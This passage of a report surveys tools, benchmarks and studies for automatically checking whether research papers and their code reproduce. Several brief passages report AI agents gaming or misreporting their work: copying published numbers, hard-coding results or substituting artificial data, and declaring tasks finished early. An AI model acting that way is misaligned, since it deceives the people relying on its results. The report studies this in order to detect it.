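| ICML | 40.2% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| NeurIPS | 47.1% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 49.3% |

At ICML, the share of papers with some code rose slightly. The 2025 figure for NeurIPS may be wrong. It implies that 2,608 papers had training or test code, while 1,927 had training code and 2,079 had test code. The combined count is 529 above the larger of these two counts, compared with at most 153 in every other year and conference. If the combined count is too high, the fall at NeurIPS was larger than the table suggests.

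Late uploads could explain some of the decline, because researchers have had years to add code for older papers. But late uploads probably can't explain all of it, since training code also became less common at CVPR 2025, which took place in June and left about seven months for uploads.

### What a complete repository contains

In 2020 Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with their code, published the ML Code Completeness Checklist. It has five items:

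1. A list of the software that the code depends on
2. Training code
3. Evaluation code
4. Trained models
5. A README with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them

Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* announced that NeurIPS 2020 would use the checklist in its code submission process. Papers with Code had joined Facebook AI a few months earlier. Meta, formerly Facebook, closed the site in July 2025.

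A program can check the first four items fairly well by looking for the right files. For the fifth, it can find the commands but can't tell whether they produce the results in the table.

Papers with Code also published a README template with six sections: introduction, requirements, pre-trained models, training, evaluation and results. Akdeniz, Tekir and Al Hinnawi (2023), in *An End-to-End System for Reproducibility Assessment of Source Code Repositories*, trained a classifier to measure how closely a README follows it. The classifier estimates how well each part of the README fits each section of the template. For every template section, the system keeps the best score, and then it averages the six:

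score = (best introduction + best requirements + … + best results) / 6

If a README has best scores of 0.9 for the introduction, 0.8 for requirements, 0.7 for training, 0.6 for evaluation and 0 for the other two, its overall score is the average, 3.0 / 6 = 0.5. On the repositories of 100 popular NeurIPS 2019 papers, these scores correlated with human assessments at 0.57. The labels are not clear-cut, since the three people who labelled a sample of 1,050 sections agreed on only 731.

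Akdeniz and colleagues call the result a reproducibility score, where 1 means reproducible, but the system does not inspect the code. A README with a well-written training section would score highly even if the training script were missing.

### Faults that simple rules can find

Many faults in research code are regular enough for a program to find without a language model. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), a blog post from October, describes a module that looks for such faults in Metacheck, a program that checks research papers. The module looks for files the code loads but the authors did not share, renamed files, absolute paths, libraries the code uses without loading, and reported values the code never computes.

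Suppose the tomato paper's script begins like this:

```
import numpy as np
photos = np.load("C:/Users/anna/tomato/photos.npy")
labels = pd.read_csv("labels_final.csv")
```

The second line uses an absolute path, which starts from the top of Anna's hard disk and works only on her computer. The third line uses `pd`, the usual abbreviation for the library pandas, but the script never loads pandas. That line also opens `labels_final.csv`, while the repository contains only `labels.csv`. A program can catch all three faults by searching for patterns and comparing file names. These checks can't determine whether `labels.csv` is the same file under an older name or an earlier version with different labels.

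The module can check the reported values only by comparing them with the code's output, so it runs the scripts if the user turns this option on. By default, the scripts run on the user's own computer, where they can reach every file and the internet. For strangers' code, the blog post recommends a container, a closed environment that Metacheck cuts off from both. Each script in a container can run for up to ten minutes unless the user changes the limit.

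The demonstration uses two versions of a small classroom experiment in psychology, one sound and one with deliberate mistakes. In the faulty version, the authors typed the results into the text by hand, some reported results have no code behind them, and the code crashes before the last analysis. The shared data also include a value that the authors removed before their own analysis without saying so. The scripts show no sign of this removal, so only recomputing the numbers can reveal it. Two made-up examples can show what the module does, but not how often it misses faults in real papers.

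### Testing agents against users' complaints

Rules can only find faults that someone anticipated. An agent that reads the paper and the whole repository could find others, but measuring its accuracy requires a list of real faults, which would take experts a long time to compile. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took its list from GitHub, where people who get stuck using a paper's code often open an "issue", a public report of the problem.

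The team collected 7,553 reported problems with the code of 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, using a language model to select the reports that concern reproducibility. If the maintainers had already dealt with a problem, the agent received the repository as it was just before the report. The agent had no internet access and could not see the reports or the history of changes. It had to list the problems a user would probably encounter, starting with the most likely, without running any code.

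An LLM judge then compared the first ten findings with the hidden reports. A finding was an exact match if it described essentially the same problem with the same trigger. One user had reported that a test command in the README didn't work on real data. The agent named the same command and explained that the script expected different arguments and loaded its weights from a folder on the developer's computer.

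A loose match only has to concern a related problem. For example, another user could not get one of the released models to work on new images. The agent reported that the repository had no instructions for training that model. The judge accepted this as a loose match, although fixing one problem would not fix the other.

On the ICLR 2026 papers, the results were as follows. The loose figures include exact matches.

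| Model and scaffold | Problems matched exactly | Problems matched loosely | Papers with at least one loose match | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 25.4% | 58.1% | 89.7% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 21.7% | 54.1% | 86.5% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 19.3% | 53.1% | 89.0% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, Codex | 13.4% | 43.4% | 82.1% | $0.22 |

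All four models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better. A conference could afford to check every submission, since 10,000 runs would cost about $12,600 with GPT-5.5 or about $2,900 with DeepSeek.

The 89.7% is less impressive than it sounds because one loose match per paper is enough, and the ICLR papers had an average of 3.6 reported problems each. An agent with an independent 58% chance of matching each problem would match at least one out of three 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 found an exact match for 59.7% of papers, which is a better guide to how often it would identify precisely what authors need to fix.

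The judge also somewhat overcounts matches. One person rechecked 150 of its decisions, rejecting 16 of the 100 matches it had accepted and finding 6 matches among the 50 pairs it had rejected.

The agents' ranking is useful to a reviewer with little time. GPT-5.5's first two findings were enough for a loose match on more than 60% of papers, and its first four on about 80%. It was best at spotting setups that differ from the paper's without causing an error, such as a missing set of weights or the wrong configuration. These differences made up more than half of all reported problems. It did less well on crashes late in training and on wrong final numbers, which often can't be detected from the files.

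Without the paper, the agent's exact matches fell from 25.4% to 20.9% of problems, but its loose matches fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%. Most of what the agent noticed was apparently visible in the repository alone.

### How many findings are wrong

Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.5% for GPT-5.5 and lower rates for the other models. The rate measures something much narrower than the accuracy of the agent's findings, so it does not imply that 96.5% of them are correct.

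The team took 150 problems that the maintainers had fixed with a clear code change, and gave the agent the repository as it was after the fix. A false positive means that the agent still reported the fixed problem. Suppose the tomato paper's maintainers had added a missing labels file after a complaint. A report that the file was still missing would count as a false positive, but reports of ten other, imaginary faults would not. The rate shows that agents rarely repeat a complaint after the fault is gone, but it doesn't measure how many of their findings are wrong.

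Two smaller checks come closer to answering that. The first covers 89 ICLR papers with a single reported problem, where GPT-5.5's top finding did not match it. The researchers reviewed these findings by hand and found concrete evidence of a plausible problem in all 89:

| Kind of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Instructions that don't fit the repository | 27 |
| Missing or unclear software requirements | 23 |
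| Missing or poorly specified artifacts | 23 |
| No procedure for evaluating or reproducing the results | 13 |
| Procedure that differs from the paper's | 3 |

Users may never report such faults because they are easy to fix. For example, one agent noticed that several training scripts needed a library missing from the list of requirements, but anyone who hit that error could install the library in a minute.

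The second check covers three repositories with no reported problems. The agent produced 18 findings, of which the reviewers judged 14 sound, 3 exaggerated and 1 unsupported. The two checks suggest that most findings have some basis, but the first covered only top-ranked findings and the second is very small. The reviewers were also judging their own system in both checks.

Every paper in the main study had at least one known problem, so the study can't show whether an agent can tell a good repository from a bad one. If an agent finds several plausible faults in every repository, a conference could use the findings to advise authors but not to decide which papers to reject.

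### When the paper and the code disagree

Code can be complete and run without errors, yet do something different from what the paper describes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, assembled 635 such discrepancies to test language models. They took 92 real ones from GitHub issues and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of real papers. There are three types:

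- **Difference:** the code does something other than what the paper describes.
- **Code omission:** the paper describes a step that the code lacks.
- **Paper omission:** the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out.

The collection excludes ordinary bugs, default settings that the user can change to the paper's values, and routine details such as adding a tiny number to avoid division by zero.

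One real difference concerns a technique called FiLM, which scales and shifts a value f inside a neural network: new f = σ × f + μ. According to the paper, two small networks calculate σ and μ. The code also passes both through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, before using them. Suppose f is 2 and the small networks give σ = 3 and μ = −2. The paper's formula gives 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. In the code, σ becomes about 0.95 and μ about 0.12, so the result is about 2.02. The code can never enlarge f by scaling it or shift it downwards, though the paper's formula allows both. Rerunning the code might reproduce the published accuracy without revealing that a model built from the paper's description would be different.

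Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper and its code and asked them to list discrepancies between the two. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, but it had an advantage because it had created them. Models did worse on long inputs, and most did worst on the newest papers, perhaps because they had seen older papers and their code during training.

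Paper omissions were the hardest type to find. A model can check the steps described in a paper against the code, but to find an omission it has to decide which of thousands of lines of code the paper should have mentioned, when most are rightly left out.

The discrepancies the models reported were usually real. For 20 papers, the researchers checked three models' findings that were not in the answer key. They confirmed 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's, but only 67.0% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model. Adding the confirmed findings to the known discrepancies, excluding minor ones, gave a total of 129, of which GPT-5 had found 51.2%. The true share is probably lower, because the answer key and all three models may have missed others.

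Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, improved on this by searching in both directions. One group of agents extracts claims from the paper and looks for them in the code, and another picks out notable steps in the code and looks for them in the paper. On the 92 real discrepancies, the share found and the number of false alarms were:

| Method, all with GPT-5.4 | Discrepancies found | False alarms |
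|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 5 |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 75.0% | 24 |
| The same with two added safeguards | 80.4% | 5 |

(The false alarms follow from the reported precision, which ignores correct findings that are missing from the answer key.)

The safeguards deal with two kinds of false alarm. If the tomato paper mentions only that the photographs were "augmented", an agent might assume this means rotating them and report a discrepancy when the code flips them instead. A second agent therefore rechecks what the paper specifies. An agent might also flag code that a paper needn't describe, such as the lines that save a log file, so the system filters out steps that have little to do with the paper's contribution. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, for example, is essential information in a paper about shrinking models but usually a minor detail in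 one about a new architecture.

The full system used only 7% more text than the single agent. The single agent's 58.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because the two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a match. On 20 recent conference papers, the full system reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while a single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. Those papers had no answer key, so it is unknown how many discrepancies the full system missed.

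A static audit can also catch faults that running the code would not reveal. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, lists several: a result typed directly into a script, a module that is never used, and artificial data in place of the dataset that the paper names. If the tomato paper's script just printed "accuracy: 91.2%", rerunning it would give a perfect match, but anyone who read the script would see the problem at once.

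Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of 188 repositories from one automated research project, mostly because datasets or trained weights were unavailable for the others. Even when the code clearly implements the paper's method, reading it can't establish that it produced the published numbers.

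## Running the released code

A checker has to run released code to find out whether it produces the published numbers. This can take a paper to the third or fourth level of verification, but code that worked on the authors' machine often fails on other computers.

### The steps and how they fail

People and agents go through roughly the same six steps:

| Step | Typical failure | In the tomato paper |
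|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the software environment | A library has changed or conflicts with another | The authors never recorded the version of the image library |
| Find the entry point, the script that starts the analysis | The README doesn't say which script to run | The folder contains `train.py`, `train2.py` and `train_new.py` |
| Obtain the data | A link is dead, or a file is missing or restricted | The script opens `labels_final.csv`, but the folder has `labels.csv` |
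| Run the code | It crashes or runs out of memory or time | It crashes after four seconds |
| Collect the outputs | Several numbers could be the right one | The script prints five accuracies |
| Compare them with the paper | The checker compares two different quantities | The checker compares accuracy on the training photographs with the paper's test accuracy |

The software environment includes the programming language, the libraries and sometimes the operating system. Libraries depend on other libraries, so installing a version that one needs can break another. Some authors avoid this problem by supplying a Dockerfile, a set of instructions that the program Docker uses to build a container with the right software installed.

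Most visible obstacles arise during setup. When Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce papers with the help of an agent, about 60% of the obstacles arose during setup, a third while the code ran, and 7% afterwards. Some obstacles are hard to foresee. In one CORE-Bench task, the program crashed because the path to its working folder was too long for a connection between its processes. GPT-5.4 diagnosed the problem when run in two different scaffolds and avoided it by loading the data in a single process.

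Mistakes in the last two steps are more dangerous because they produce no error message. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failed attempts at CORE-Bench tasks. In the largest group, 18 attempts, the agent chose the wrong metric or calculated it wrongly. One agent computed all four scores that the task could have referred to and reported the wrong one.

### Running code in bulk before agents

Before agents could repair code, researchers ran large collections of it to see how much still worked. Collberg and Proebsting started with 601 computer science papers. They tried to get the code to work but did not check its results. Coakley and colleagues give the study's success rate as 48.3%.

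Jupyter notebooks allow a stricter test, because a notebook stores both code and its output, so a program can rerun the code and compare the new output with the stored output. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, tried to run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub. About 24% ran without errors, and 4% reproduced the stored output. Many notebooks on GitHub are exercises or drafts, so the rates for published research could differ.

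For *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran code that researchers had published with their data. They tested more than 9,000 files in R, a programming language for statistics, from the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive. At first, 74% of the files failed. After a program corrected some common errors, 56% still failed, so the automatic corrections fixed about a quarter of the failing files.

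Such errors are easier to catch before publication, when the author can still find a missing file. *Toward Reusable Science with Readable Code and Reproducibility* (Bahaidarah, Penumaka and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that does this for R. It runs a researcher's uploaded code in a clean environment and returns any errors.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can do this work. Siegel and colleagues built it from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. They set aside 45 of the papers for testing. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, with the same questions but less help at each level:

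| Level | What the agent receives | Score of GPT-4o mini in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a finished run | 44% |
| Medium | A Docker command that runs the code | 33% |
| Hard | The README, code and data | 16% |

The agent only has to find the right numbers at the easy level, but at the hard level it has to install the software and work out what to run.

The questions are about specific results, such as the true positive rate at a point on a curve. A numerical answer must fall within the prediction interval from three earlier runs. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

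When the benchmark appeared, the best agents solved about 20% of the hard tasks. On December 3, 2025, its developers declared it solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had originally scored 42% in the developers' scaffold, CORE-Agent. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78%.

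Carlini also noticed grading errors. After checking the answers by hand, the developers accepted the agent's answers to eight tasks with faulty grading and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. This raised the score to 95%, with two tasks still unsolved. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the whole run as $87, or about $2 per paper.

The 95% isn't directly comparable with the other leaderboard scores, because the developers regraded only the top agent by hand. Under automatic grading, the top agent scored 78% and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, scored 62%.

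The original tasks were also easier than checking a typical paper. Each paper's code had to finish within 45 minutes, and the questions covered only some of the paper's results. Siegel and colleagues excluded papers whose code they could not run, which are the papers a checker most needs help with.

### What the solved benchmark still revealed

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported flaws in 31 of the 45 hard tasks after a closer examination. Fifteen tasks had errors, and 20 had shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing the result; four had both.

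Some of the errors made agents look worse than they were. One question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. Shortcuts made agents look better than they were. For example, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a graph because the plotting library always assigns its colors in the same order. Many of these flaws had gone unnoticed because weaker agents got stuck during installation.

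Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly and five configurations of OpenAI models each missed one.

They also built a set of 19 tasks, mainly from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark did not cover. Two of the 12 agents they tested solved all 19, and the worst solved 16. These scores may be slightly too high. The team found and removed five faulty tasks by looking at the ones that agents had failed, so they were less likely to find faults that helped agents pass.

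Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times on the corrected tasks and found that the agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The agents passed 93% of the time but rated their confidence in their answers at only 32% on average. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although failed commands did not predict wrong answers. A person therefore can't use an agent's confidence to decide which results to recheck.

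Even an update to the scaffold can change the results. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, than with a later version, where it gave up sooner. A report on an automated check should therefore give the scaffold's version as well as its name.

### Agents as assistants

In the randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from papers, 25 with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took an estimated 2.11 times as long, after adjusting for differences between papers and people. In 19 of the assisted attempts, the agent needed no help after the person had started it. The agent left 2 of 114 obstacles unresolved, while people working without AI left 11 of 60.

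The experiment measured speed, not accuracy. For two of the ten machine learning papers, no attempt matched the published figure, and nobody knows whether the papers or the attempts were wrong. The participants were also testing their own hypothesis, and they knew when they had an agent.

A larger experiment with ChatGPT found no such advantage. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 288 researchers in 103 teams reproduced social science results and looked for coding errors. Teams with ChatGPT as an assistant did no better than teams without it, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse. The tools may explain why the two experiments had different results, since an agent that installs software and reads the error messages itself saves more work than a chatbot that gives advice.

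### 384 political science papers

Agents have also made it possible to check whole journals. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled 384 quantitative papers from three leading political science journals, eight per journal for every year from 2010 to 2025. Their workflow downloads each paper's replication package (the code, data and instructions its authors deposited), prepares the code and runs all of it. It records every estimate from every regression (a statistical model that relates an outcome to other variables).

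A language model that can read images then extracts the estimates from the paper's regression tables. The workflow rounds each estimate from the code to the number of decimals in the paper and requires an exact match. If a table gives −0.984, an output of −0.98352 matches, but −0.98349 does not, because it rounds to −0.983. This strict rule makes sense because most regressions, unlike neural network training, give the same answer every time.

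Most of the failures occurred before any code ran:

| Stage | Papers | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 | 100% |
| Replication package is public | 275 | 72% |
| Data are accessible and code can run | 251 | 65% |
| All estimates in the main regression tables match | 237 | 62% |

Of the 251 papers that the workflow could test, 94% reproduced in full. Half of the papers that reached the run stage took less than ten minutes.

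One example is a 2017 paper by Miguel Rueda on vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran the paper's 25 scripts and matched 31 of 35 estimates. The other four needed survey data that Rueda was not allowed to share. The workflow rated the paper "largely reproducible", the label for matches between 80% and 100%, although nothing was wrong with the code.

After weighting the sample by how many papers each journal published, Xu and Yang estimate that 30% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals tightened their data rules in 2015 and 2016, and 80% afterwards. They credit the journals' own checks in particular. The timing fits, but data sharing was also becoming more common generally, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

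The workflow ignores figures. It also does not compare standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, so a paper could pass even if it wrongly calls a result statistically significant. Estimates with few decimals can also match by chance. A reported 0.03 matches any output from 0.025 to 0.035, and a replication package may print hundreds of estimates. The workflow reduces this risk by using each output only once and by looking for matches to whole tables.

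### 4,452 economics packages

A much larger study appeared in September 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected the available replication packages for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals. In their workflow, a language model reruns the calculations and compares the results with the published findings. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles (78%), counting their appendices.

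This percentage and Xu and Yang's 94% measure different things, although they seem to conflict. Theirs covers the main regression tables of papers with accessible data, while here one discrepancy anywhere in an article or its appendix is enough for a flag. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 300 numbers, and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of differing from the code's output. The chance of at least one discrepancy is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%. A literature in which 99.5% of the numbers reproduce could therefore give the same headline figure.

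The total doesn't show how serious the discrepancies are, because a misprint in an appendix counts as much as an error that overturns the main finding. It also doesn't show how many flags are correct. Schwartz and colleagues describe reproducing the original results as, in part, a check on whether their workflow interprets the code correctly, so a discrepancy may come from the workflow rather than the paper. They are still revising the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and the calculations for the appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

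Other studies suggest that serious errors are much rarer than flags. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on 110 economics and political science papers that people checked by hand. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about a quarter of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

*The Economist* ran a different kind of test with Refine, a company that checks research. Cowen (2026) quotes the results in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. AI models reviewed 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and a person then checked the serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The review covered mistakes of every kind, so its rate can't be applied to the NBER flags, but it shows that a large number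 of issues can come with few seriously flawed papers.

| Study | Papers | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang | 251 with accessible data | Estimates in the main regression tables | 94% match in full |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 | Calculations in articles and appendices | Discrepancies flagged in 78% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 | Published claims and code, by hand | Over 85% reproducible, coding errors in about 25% |

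Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on individual observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change is less alarming when the original estimate is close to zero, since going from 0.001 to 0.003 is a 200% increase, but it is a weakness when the estimate supports the article's main claim.

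Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and benefits from evidence that they are useful in research. The paper discloses this and says that Anthropic does not endorse the results. The link is a good reason for independent researchers to check a sample of the flags against the original articles, though it does not mean the counts are wrong.

### Judging the seriousness of a problem

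REPRO-Bench tests whether an agent can judge how reproducible a paper is, which can't be determined from a match rate or a count of flags. It contains 112 social science papers that people had already tried to reproduce. The agent receives each paper with its replication package and scores its reproducibility on a four-point scale. The score must match the one derived from the human reproduction report.

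In 2025, the best existing agent gave the right score for 21% of the papers in REPRO-Bench, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. A version adapted to the task reached about 37%. Current agents would probably do better, as they have on CORE-Bench, but REPRO-Bench is harder, and getting better at installing software isn't enough to solve it. CORE-Bench tells the agent which number to find, whereas REPRO-Bench requires the agent to find the inconsistencies itself and decide whether they are minor, which human experts may also disagree about.

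### When a repair changes the experiment

Agents repair the code, so they succeed where bulk execution failed. But every repair alters the released code slightly, and some repairs change the experiment.

Suppose the function missing from the tomato paper's image library is the one that shrinks the photographs. An agent could install the old version of the library, which would restore what the authors ran. If it instead replaced the function with a newer one that blends neighboring pixels differently, the program would train on slightly different photographs. If the program then got 88% instead of 91.2%, nobody could tell whether the paper or the repair caused the difference.

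Nadgir and colleagues told the agent in their experiment not to change any script's "scientific logic". It could change only what the code needed to run on a new computer, such as library versions, file paths, outdated functions and settings. This is a good rule, but as the tomato example shows, replacing an outdated function can change the result. Several common repairs need a closer look:

| Repair | What it could change | Does the run still count? |
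|---|---|---|
| Install the authors' library version | Nothing | Yes |
| Correct a file path | Nothing, if it leads to the same file | Yes |
| Replace an outdated function | The calculation | Yes, if the old and new functions give the same output |
| Use `labels.csv` instead of `labels_final.csv` | The data | Only if there is evidence that the contents are the same |
| Skip a script that crashes | Any result that depends on it | Only for results that don't |
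| Train for fewer rounds to save time | The experiment | No |
| Rewrite the analysis | The whole calculation | No, but it can count as a reproduction with new code |

Xu and Yang list ten papers that their workflow repaired. Most of the repairs dealt with missing or outdated software. In one case, the script used a column name that was not in the data, and in several others the workflow skipped a failing script and ran the rest. Xu and Yang write that all ten papers then reproduced in full, but they list one as only partly reproducible. Without the repairs to the other nine, the success rate would have been 91% instead of 94%. The rate for untouched code would probably be lower still, because the workflow also routinely corrects file paths and similar problems.

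Agents also succeed more often when they repair the released code than when they replace it. In the CORE-Bench runs that Nadgir and colleagues analyzed, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that abandoned the released code and wrote their own. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it exists not only because agents rewrite the code for harder papers. In one failure, an agent could not install an R library, so it rebuilt the analysis with different data preparation and got a different number.

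An agent that repairs code until the output matches the paper will tend to keep changes that improve the match, whether or not they are right. Xu and Yang's workflow has a mild version of this bias, because only papers that don't match well at first get repairs, up to three rounds of them, before the final verdict. The risk there is small because a wrong repair is unlikely to make dozens of estimates match to the last decimal. It is much greater when the target is a single accuracy figure with a tolerance of 5%, since many wrong versions of a program could fall within that range.

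In Xu and Yang's workflow, the language model decides which step to run next and how to respond to an error, but ordinary programs do all the calculations. When the model proposes a repair for a new kind of error, a person reviews it before it becomes a general rule for later papers. The rules are fixed within each version of the workflow, so rerunning the same version on the same package gives the same numbers.

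A checker who uses a general-purpose agent can get some of this protection by saving the original code and recording every change. Others can then see whether a successful run depended on a corrected path or a new training setting. It also helps to hide the target value from the agent until the repairs are finished, although this means removing it from the paper, the README and any saved output.

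## Rebuilding results from the paper alone

Running released code can't show whether the paper describes the work well enough for someone else to repeat it. To test that, a checker has to write new code from the text without using the released code. If the new code reproduces the published result, people who can't get the original code can still use the method. Raff checked 255 papers this way by hand, and agents can now attempt it too.

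### Weak agent or incomplete paper?

Suppose an agent gets the tomato paper and the photographs, writes its own program and reaches 85% instead of 91.2%. The agent may have made a mistake. Or the authors may have averaged five models without mentioning it, and then no reader could have known what to do. The published figure could also be wrong. One failed attempt can't distinguish between these explanations, but further evidence can:

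| Further evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A second agent succeeds with the same text | The first agent made a mistake or a worse guess |
| A skilled person succeeds with the same text | The agent was too weak |
| Several agents make different choices at the same step | The paper leaves that step open |
| The agent succeeds after the authors supply one detail | The paper left out that detail |
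| The authors' own code doesn't give the result either | The published figure is wrong, or the released code is incomplete |

The first row is the easiest to test but the least conclusive, because an agent can succeed by a lucky guess. Kohler and colleagues give an example from an economics paper whose data record political parties as numbers. The paper doesn't specify which number stands for the Democrats. One agent assumed 100 and another correctly assumed 200. The second agent got closer to the published results, although both worked from the same incomplete paper.

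### Tracing discrepancies to their causes

To study the causes of failure systematically, Kohler and colleagues chose 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced in full with the authors' code, so bad code or invented numbers were unlikely to explain a failure.

A language model first extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agent received this description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write a program that filled in each table. It did not receive the paper, because agents in early trials had often copied the published results when they could see them.

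The best combination was GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, at an average cost of $7.54 per paper. Among the regression coefficients it produced:

- 91% had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%.
- Over 80% fell within the published estimate's 95% confidence interval.
- 43% were within 2% of the published value.

These figures leave out the coefficients that the agent never produced, about a fifth of the total. If those are counted as failures, the agent got the right sign for about 74% of all coefficients.

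When a table was reproduced poorly, another agent compared the new program with the authors' code, found where the two diverged and checked whether the paper had described that step. The most common cause was a description in the paper that was incomplete or didn't match the code. The rebuilding agent's errors were the next most common cause, but made up a fairly small share for the strongest agents. Missing data and details lost during extraction explained many of the rest.

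This is good evidence that incomplete papers now limit rebuilding more than weak agents do, at least for regressions in social science. But a language model made the attributions, and it could easily count as an omission something that any economist would assume. The method also needs the authors' code, so a checker can't use it on papers published without code.

A single run is also weak evidence for assigning blame for a failed reproduction. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers, the overall grade for most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount between any two runs.

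### How PaperBench works

PaperBench is the best-known test of rebuilding in machine learning. Starace and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, built it in 2025 from 20 papers that ICML 2024 had selected for special presentation. An attempt goes through five steps:

1. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the authors clear up ambiguities. It may search the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction.
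2. It writes all the code from scratch, including one script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs every experiment.
3. The evaluators copy the code to a clean machine and run the script there. This separates results that the code really produces from numbers that the agent typed in.
4. An LLM judge, which makes some mistakes of its own, marks each requirement in the paper's rubric as met or unmet.
5. A program combines the marks into one score between 0 and 100%.

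Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric together with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 individual requirements, each specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The agent never sees them, so it must work out from the paper which experiments matter. There are three kinds of requirement:

| Kind | What the attempt must show | Main evidence for the judge |
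|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code looks like a correct implementation | Source code |
| Execution | The script actually ran that part of the experiment | Source code and log |
| Result match | The output agrees with a result in the paper | Log and output files |

A rubric could consist only of result matches, since reproducing a paper means matching all its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of criteria so that an agent would get credit for partial progress.

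The addendum gives agents the authors' clarifications, so failures are less likely to come from gaps in the paper, and scores better reflect the agents' ability. But a high score doesn't show that the published text was sufficient, because the agent also had the addendum.

### How a score adds up

A rubric is a tree whose branches are weighted by importance. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. A small rubric for the tomato paper could have branches for the new method, a baseline, and an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of the method to see whether it matters).

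| Branch | Weight | Requirements met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Baseline | 1 | All | 1 |
| Ablation | 1 | None | 0 |

score = (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2.33 / 4 ≈ 0.58

If the method's three requirements are that the code gives more weight to misclassified photographs, that the script trains the network, and that the accuracy comes close to 91.2%, the agent could miss the last one and still score 58%. A PaperBench score of 58% therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 58% of a paper's results, or that it reproduced the main one.

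### Scores since 2025

In PaperBench's main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it often stopped early and declared it had finished. In a second scaffold, which made agents use all the available time, o1 rose to 24.4%, while Claude fell to 16.1%.

Starace and colleagues also hired eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The o1 agent was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. These three papers therefore contained enough information for a score well above o1's, but the attempts don't show whether people missed the remaining 59% because the papers left out information or because they needed more time.

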